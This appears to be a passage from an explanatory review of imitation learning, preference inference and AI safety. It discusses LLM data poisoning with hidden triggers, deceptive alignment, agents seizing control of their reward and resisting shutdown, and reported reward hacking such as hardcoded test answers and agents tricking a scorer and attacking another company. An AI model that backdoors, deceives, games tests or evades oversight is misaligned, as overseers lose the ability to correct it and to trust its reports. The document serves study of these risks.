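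In the park, the agent takes action 4, which knocks over the bin and scores 10, while the reference policy takes action 2 and scores 2. Someone who sees the damage prefers the reference policy's run. A correction of −9 to action 4 lowers its score to 1, and the retrained agent takes action 3. Demonstrations may not include the accident, but an optimiser finds it straight away, so the people who can correct it get to see it.

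On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from a formula applied to the true reward, so the tests don't show how well it works with people who overlook things.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal the goal by itself

All of these methods need a correct model of how a person's goal leads to what she does. This is a stronger requirement than *k*-adequacy, which only limits the expert's average hidden loss.

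The standard formula is wrong for the litter collector. She takes action 1 in 60% of cases and action 3 in only 9%, perhaps out of habit. With b = 1, the values that best fit her behaviour place action 3 ln(0.60/0.09) = 1.9 below action 1, although its true value is 2 above. They place action 4 only 4.1 below action 1, although its true value is 41 below. More demonstrations would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

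We might hope to learn the model of the expert from her behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour her *planner*, which includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of planner and goal produce the same behaviour. For a collector who always takes action 3, they include:

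- She wants nothing and takes action 3 regardless.
- Her only goal is to take action 3, and she pursues it perfectly.
- Her only goal is to avoid action 3, and she is perfectly bad at pursuing it.

Any goal fits the expert's behavior, given a suitable planner. Observing her in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same reasoning as Everitt and colleagues' result on corrupted rewards to conclude that, whatever the agent does, some goal makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

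Scientists normally handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three explanations above are among the simplest available, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They also show that for any reasonable explanation there is another, about as simple, with exactly the opposite goal. For example, changing the signs of both b and the goal in the standard formula leaves every probability the same, so an expert who is good at pursuing V behaves exactly like one who is equally bad at pursuing −V. Researchers rule out the second expert by assuming that b is positive, which no observation could justify.

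A written reward doesn't solve the problem, because writing a reward is also behaviour. The agent has to assume that the designers were trying to write a good one.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need, but they label it a conjecture. A critic can reply that human behaviour is complicated, and that a real goal and a real set of biases may be the shortest way to describe it. The critic can also object that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics, where absurd laws and absurd initial conditions can also describe the history of the universe, yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well.

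*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post on the paper, notes that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use in practice. But an agent acts on the goal it infers, so it matters a great deal whether that goal is V or −V. Simplicity slightly favours V, because the explanation with −V needs two extra minus signs. If those take five bits to describe, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of V. More data never reduces the remaining 3% chance that the goal is −V.

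The argument shows that designers have to supply some assumption about people, but it doesn't show that they will fail to find a good one. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a designer could try to write down.

The assumption can also be fairly weak. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the expert does reasonably well. They keep every reward on which the best policy beats the expert by no more than some margin, then train a policy to have low regret on all of them. In the park, the best policy beats the expert by 1.93 on V, by 8.43 on U and by about 41 on −V, so a margin of 2 keeps V and rejects U and −V. The candidate rewards have to be on a fixed scale, because dividing −V by 100 would shrink its gap to 0.41, which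 is within the margin. The designers have to guess the margin. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict one and adjusting it according to the results.

### Careless experts and biased selection

In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, poor demonstrations sometimes made agents perform worse. The expert played Enduro badly, and agents did better at it without demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the winning trick of tunnelling behind the wall, so automatically ranking the expert's clips above the agent's made the results worse. Human annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be making progress. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless behaviour.

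Rare accidents cause a different problem, because the standard formula gives serious mistakes almost no probability. With b = 1, an ordinary run favours V over U by about 730 to 1, but an accident favours U by about 7 × 10¹⁸ to 1, so one accident cancels six to seven ordinary runs. In a file of 1,000 runs with ten accidents, the agent still correctly infers that the collector cares about damage.

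Now suppose the designers keep only the 5% of runs that score highest on U. This leaves all ten accidents and 40 runs of action 3. The accidents now outweigh the other runs, and the agent becomes practically certain that damage doesn't matter. Every run is genuine, but the designers used the faulty reward to choose the evidence that was supposed to correct it.

The demonstrations and the reward also share an error if an employer pays collectors by the piece and they learn to knock over bins, or if a program selects worked solutions for a language model and accepts some wrong ones. If an agent treats the two signals as independent, it counts the error twice and becomes more confident in the wrong goal because they agree.

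### Poisoned data

An attacker can also plant false demonstrations. Avoiding risky places can protect an agent from corrupt states, but not from false demonstrations, because they are in the data before the agent starts to act.

The number of false examples can matter more than their share of the data. Suppose none of the honest demonstrations took place in snow, and an attacker adds 100 in which the collector knocks over the bin in the snow. A faithful imitator will then knock over the bin whenever it snows, whether the data contains 1,000 honest demonstrations or a million, but will show no sign of the fault in other weather.

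*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the number of corrupted examples an attacker needs hardly depends on dataset size. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models learned from 24,500 demonstrations, 4,500 of which showed refusals of harmful requests. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a hidden signal. Without the signal, they almost always refused.

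Later training on honest data often removes the effect, but not always. Sanderson and colleagues found that training on honest human comparisons brought compliance close to zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the 2025 study, safety training did the same for one model with 6.9 billion parameters, and it greatly weakened but did not remove the effect in GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned from 90 or 180 corrupted examples out of 10,000. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 6% in one small model, but in another the rate rose from 84% to 86%.

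A model trained on corrupted demonstrations may still be capable of the harmful behaviour even when it seems to have stopped. Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted 5% of the comparisons used to train a reward model. This brought the harmful behaviour back in models that had learned from corrupted demonstrations, but had no meaningful effect on models that had learned from honest ones. Designers who tested either corrupted dataset with all the other data honest would have concluded that the attack had failed.

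## What these models imply for controlling advanced AI

Many researchers worry that advanced AI could cause irreversible harm, and in particular that a highly capable AI might take control of the infrastructure people depend on and leave them unable to stop it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that this danger comes mainly from agents that pursue goals over long periods, and that an AI that only imitates people would very probably not cause human extinction.

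### Why a good imitator might be safe

Their basic argument is short.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human.
4. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a human's, and an advanced imitator will get close.

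One objection to the first premise is that nobody has taken over the world because nobody was able to. In that case, the demonstrations contain no evidence about what people would do if they could. An imitator with a person's abilities also has a person's limits, so it would be fairly safe whatever its motives. The objection matters more for the plan in Cohen's forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, which asks whether many imitators running much faster than people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. These imitators would have more power than any group of people has ever had, and no demonstration shows how people behave in that position.

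The fourth premise also needs care, because log loss hardly penalises an imitator for giving a little probability to things people never do. If an imitator departs from human behaviour once in 100,000 decisions, it will do so about 10,000 times in a billion decisions. But scattered mistakes don't add up to a takeover, which would need many coordinated steps. If a plan required 20 particular departures in a row, the chance of producing them by accident would be at most 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone making a serious objection therefore has to explain what could coordinate the mistakes. In most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer, the proposed coordinator is something inside the imitator.

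### A planner hidden in the imitator

*Deceptive alignment* is the hardest of the six to dismiss, because it explains why good results in training wouldn't reveal the problem. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues.

1. A neural network can predict human actions by simulating people and reporting the result.
2. A different network might contain a planner with its own goal. The planner knows that it is part of a program on a computer, that training will alter it if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training.
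3. The planner predicts well during training so that its goal survives, and pursues that goal afterwards.
4. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so the data can't rule out the second one.

Cohen and Hutter reject the second step because nothing would lead the planner to form those beliefs. The planner exists only if it helps the network predict. It has never observed its choices affecting anything beyond the current calculation, so a world model in which they affect nothing else fits all its observations. A model in which they also affect the outside world is more complex, because it needs an extra rule for how they do so.

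This reply is less convincing for a language model trained on detailed descriptions of how people train and use language models. Cohen and Hutter accept that the planner would understand the outside world, but argue that this doesn't mean it would know how its own choices come to affect that world. It is still an open question whether such a rule would be complex for a network trained on those descriptions.

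They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, and during training the planner only approves that part's output. A component that always approved would do just as well, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use. If the planner and the imitating part share parameters, the planner should still deteriorate, much as a network trained on pictures and music would get worse at music if it were later trained only on pictures.

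Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The argument also gives no estimate of how quickly the planner would deteriorate, so training might end too soon. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, which also favours imitation, acknowledges that getting a learned model to generalise properly is hard, especially if it keeps learning after deployment.

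### Unlikely hypotheses about people

AI researcher David Krueger objected in 2019 that "achieve X as well as possible" is often easier to describe than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore conclude that people are perfect planners and then plan perfectly itself.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would quickly refute this, since perfect planners would act very differently from people. If the perfect-planner hypothesis gives each observed human action a probability of 1/1,000, and a more realistic hypothesis gives it 1/2, then ten actions shift the odds by a factor of about 10²⁷ towards the realistic hypothesis.

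In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called this a very good argument but said he was thinking of neural networks, not Bayesian learners. A network might suddenly discover planning and only later learn how limited human planning is, and it could be dangerous in between. The danger depends on what the network can do at that stage. If it only makes predictions about recorded data, designers could train it past this stage before letting it act, but an imitator that acts while learning would not have that protection.

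Some strange hypotheses remain, including those in which the expert behaves normally until something new happens and then seeks reward. If describing the switch takes 60 bits, the theorem about learned copies guarantees that these hypotheses have at least about 1 part in 10¹⁸ of the total weight. If their weight is close to that minimum, an imitator that samples from its own predictions would almost never act on them. But a reward maximiser with a KL penalty can deliberately act on them, for a one-off KL penalty of at most 60 bits. Cohen and Hutter can therefore consistently trust a pure imitator while warning against maximising reward with a penalty for departing from that imitator.

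Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a stranger possibility about predictors that consider every hypothesis. Intelligent beings in another world might broadcast data that matched ours, hoping that a predictor would treat them as a plausible source of its data and copy a harmful "mistake" they made at a critical moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to draw the world they imitate from some distribution of important worlds. A hypothesis that draws our world directly from the same distribution explains the data equally well without the beings, so it should be simpler. Christiano, Cohen and Hutter have not settled the disagreement.

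### Teaching only what both can do

Even a safe imitator may not be capable enough to replace agents that maximise reward. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an imitator has to reproduce people in detail, including quirks irrelevant to the task, while a reward maximiser can model only what it needs. Dangerous agents might therefore be developed before accurate imitators. Cohen replied that an agent able to take over the world would also have to model people's strategic thinking, but he agreed that learning tasks such as chess takes much less data from reward than from imitation.

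Christiano was concerned about systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others. An AI might be able to manipulate people before it could imitate them. His proposal in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is for the human to do the task in a way the AI can copy. It takes the form of a game with three players:

- **Hugh**, a human, always completes the task. As long as he does, he tries to look like Arthur.
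- **Arthur**, the AI that is learning the task, tries to look like Hugh. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is.
- **Eva**, another AI, sees what each of them does and guesses which one is Hugh.

Suppose the task is to clear a park of litter. Hugh picks it up with his fingers, which Arthur can't do. Arthur has a suction hose, which Hugh can't operate. Eva soon learns that only Hugh uses his fingers, so Arthur can't fool her. But both can use a litter grabber, so Hugh switches to one, and Arthur can learn to clear the park by copying him. Without a grabber, the game would fail, even though each could clear the park alone.

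The game can teach only what Christiano calls the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur. To see why, suppose the players have stopped improving and Arthur still can't do the task.

1. Hugh always succeeds, and the game assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure, so she can tell the two apart.
2. Her rule divides all the ways of doing the task into those that look like Hugh and those that look like Arthur.
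3. Arthur can't learn any of the ways that look like Hugh, or he would use one to fool her.
4. Hugh can't learn any of the ways that look like Arthur, or he would switch to one.

The game fails only when Eva can tell the ways available to Hugh apart from those available to Arthur. Ordinary imitation can fail even when a way is available to both. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example in which Hugh sometimes collects a star in a video game, and Arthur can't learn to do the same. If Eva decides that anyone who collects stars is human, Arthur may spend all his time chasing stars and score very few points, even if he could match Hugh's score in another way. The solution is for Hugh to stop collecting stars.

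Only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully planned catastrophe much less likely. Eva can also treat a catastrophic action as evidence that Arthur took it, if she recognises the danger. Hugh must understand Eva's rule well enough to work around it, which is easy for stars but may be hard for a complicated neural network.

Cohen wrote at first that the proposal seemed to do no better than imitation. He also worried that Arthur, the imitator, would have an incentive to take over the world and switch off Eva, its judge. He then qualified this worry because in current systems of this kind, the imitator gets information about its judge only through the updates to its own parameters.

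The game can't teach Arthur to do anything Hugh can't do. To raise that limit, *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* proposes that the AI imitate a human who is helped by AI assistants trained in the same way. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyses a version in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a human who can consult the current model. With unlimited training, the result would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Its safety would depend on who those people were and what they did, and its ability on whether they could break hard problems into easier ones. It might therefore fail on problems that require a flash of insight.

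### Taking control of the reward

An AI trained with a reward can learn methods that no human could demonstrate. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way would try to take control of the reward itself. Cohen explains their main example in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

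In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. This assumes away the usual difficulty, because the number on the box is exactly what the designers care about. But the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same, so the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward may depend on the number on the box (the *distal* model) or on the number the camera sees (the *proximal* model).

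The agent could find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent considers both models equally likely, and it loses ten steps of reward, or 6 in total, by running the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then show the camera a 1 and gain 0.4 per step. With a million steps left, the expected gain is about 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 200,000. With only twenty steps left, ten remain after the test, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 6 it loses.

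The test would confirm the proximal model. To keep the camera reading 1, the agent would have to stop people from removing the paper or shutting the agent down, and the surest way to do this would be to take over the world, if it could.

The argument has six assumptions. The second column gives cases where Cohen thinks they could fail, taken mostly from the interview and his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

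| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | On narrow tasks that don't require working out a new goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | In pessimistic agents and quantilizers |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model | In a chess program, for which "winning gives reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers |
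| It can test the two models cheaply | If it cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
| Intervening is probably possible if it has enough options and no theoretical argument rules it out | If it and its operator are sealed in a room until the run ends |
| It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, when winning is possible | If no AI ever becomes that capable |

Cohen also considers having a person approve every action. He expects this to add little, because an agent that needs to gain power unnoticed would already choose actions that look harmless.

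### Whether trained agents aim at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the first assumption. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent rewarded for picking up litter develops the ability and tendency to pick up litter but needn't care about the reward. A commenter on Cohen's essay compares such an agent to a monk who knows that drugs would feel wonderful but avoids them because they would change what he wants.

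Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and can play each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts to work out what raises the score, and then do that. So it treats its observations of the score as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with those observations. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on whether the agent also has some deeper reason for wanting a high score.

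*When is reward ever the optimization target?* includes a reply which similarly argues that a simple training algorithm may produce a network whose target is reward, even though the algorithm itself does not represent reward as a goal. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward, and occasionally they swap. A policy-gradient algorithm contains no model of the levers, but it may train a network to switch after five failures. A reward-maximising Bayesian would do the same if, for example, the odds of a swap started at 1 to 32 and doubled with each failure, because five failures would make them even.

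These replies show that reward-seeking can be the best policy for an agent that faces many new tasks, but not that training will find that policy, or that an agent that learned to chase scores in games would do the same elsewhere. Turner's view doesn't rule out a takeover, though. As one of Cohen's critics points out, an agent with a goal other than reward might seize control of its reward to stop further training from changing that goal.

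The claim that intervention leads to catastrophe also needs support. The commenter who described the monk accepted that advanced agents might intervene in their reward but couldn't see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions. Cohen answers that the agent would compete with people for resources. If more energy and better defences could cut its chance of ever losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would pursue them, leaving people without what they need to grow food. This argument depends on the agent maximising reward over a very long time and placing no value on restraint.

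In his essay, Cohen estimates that humanity has at most a 61% chance of surviving if human-level AI arrives by 2070. To get this upper bound, he uses probabilities that he considers optimistic and adds up the routes to survival as though no two could occur together. He gives a 10% probability to one route, in which at least one of the six assumptions fails for every dangerous agent built by people who take no precautions. These figures are his own judgements, and someone persuaded by Turner's objection would give that route a much higher probability.

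### When hidden benefits and harms are both very large

Of Carey's cases, high-stakes work most closely matches the one in which hidden rewards have no limit in either direction. In that case, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Real stakes are finite, but they can be large enough to make the other guarantees useless.

Quantilizers, for example, work well only if the expert does little good that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose an engineer stops work to report a dangerous fault in 2% of her shifts. Each report prevents a loss of 1,000, so the reports are worth an average of 20 per shift. But the explicit reward counts only output, so these are her lowest-scoring shifts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects from the highest-scoring tenth of her shifts, so it never reports a fault and loses the whole 20. If hidden benefits can be as large as a million, Carey's formula lowers the guarantee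 for q = 0.1 by 9 million. Quantilizing is better suited to narrow parts of the work, where the agent is unlikely to stop doing valuable things that the reward doesn't measure.

Approximate imitation has a similar problem. If hidden rewards lie between minus one million and one million, an imitator whose behaviour has a total variation distance of 0.001 from the expert's can lose up to 2,000 in hidden reward. An agent with a KL penalty can lose up to about 45,000 if its divergence from the expert is 0.001 nats. An imitator therefore has to become more accurate as the stakes rise, and designers can't check its accuracy on events too rare to appear in their tests.

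The guarantees for asking a mentor limit the added risk of catastrophe, so no one has to assign a numerical value to catastrophe. But in the earlier example of a million-step run, the limit was about 3%. That might be acceptable for a robot near a frozen pond, but not for a system that could permanently damage a whole society. The mentor may also be unable to prevent damage on that scale.

### Models that predict text and then maximise reward

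Current language models first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, and then train on rewards. In Cohen's terms, they start as imitators, which have no incentive to gain power, and reward training gives them one. He therefore objects to calling reward training "alignment". He sees a possible path to safety if the model stays very close to an imitator that "knows what it knows", but training without a KL penalty doesn't require the model to stay close. All the guarantees assume that the learner doesn't deliberately underperform in training.

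Language models learn from text that no single trusted expert wrote, including stories about AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, one of which is that a model might continue such a story by acting it out. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a model that imitates them would produce a plot rather than a workable plan. Reward training weakens this reply because it can make a model better at planning than the authors it learned from.

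The argument about taking control of the reward doesn't fit these models exactly either, because it concerns an agent that plans for the long term, and rewards in training usually cover a single answer or task. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, or run. Such an agent has less reason to take over the world than one that plans for the long term. But an agent that works on one task for days has more time to look for ways to interfere with its score than a chatbot that gives one answer.

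Reward hacking is common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test set or play down problems to score well. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of a system trying to do well in training and evaluations. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation had worked for days to trick the scorer and had attacked another company, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored.

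Turner argues in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that such behaviour doesn't refute his view. He thinks fewer people would believe it did if everyone called it "specification gaming" instead of the misleading "reward hacking". A model that writes test answers into its code may be trying to maximise its score or repeating a habit that earned reward in training. Habit is a harder explanation to apply when agents investigate an unfamiliar scorer, though persistence and curiosity about scoring could also be habits that training rewarded.

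To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change what a model believes about the reward while keeping the task the same. A model that aims at reward, unlike one that acts from habit, should then change its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, develop such a method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

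The two explanations also imply different wider effects of reward hacking. If it is a habit, it should spread mainly to situations that resemble training, and designers could reduce it by fixing the tests that rewarded it. If the model aims at reward, fixing one test would only make it look for another weakness. The small model that learned from demonstrations of cheating suggests that habits can spread too, since researchers had to add a penalty to stop it from cheating under other prompts.

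Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term without imposing the same rules on imitation learners. Current models don't fit neatly into either group, so a regulator following this advice would need to know how much reward training a model had received, how long the training tasks were, and how closely its developers had kept its behavior to that of the original imitator.
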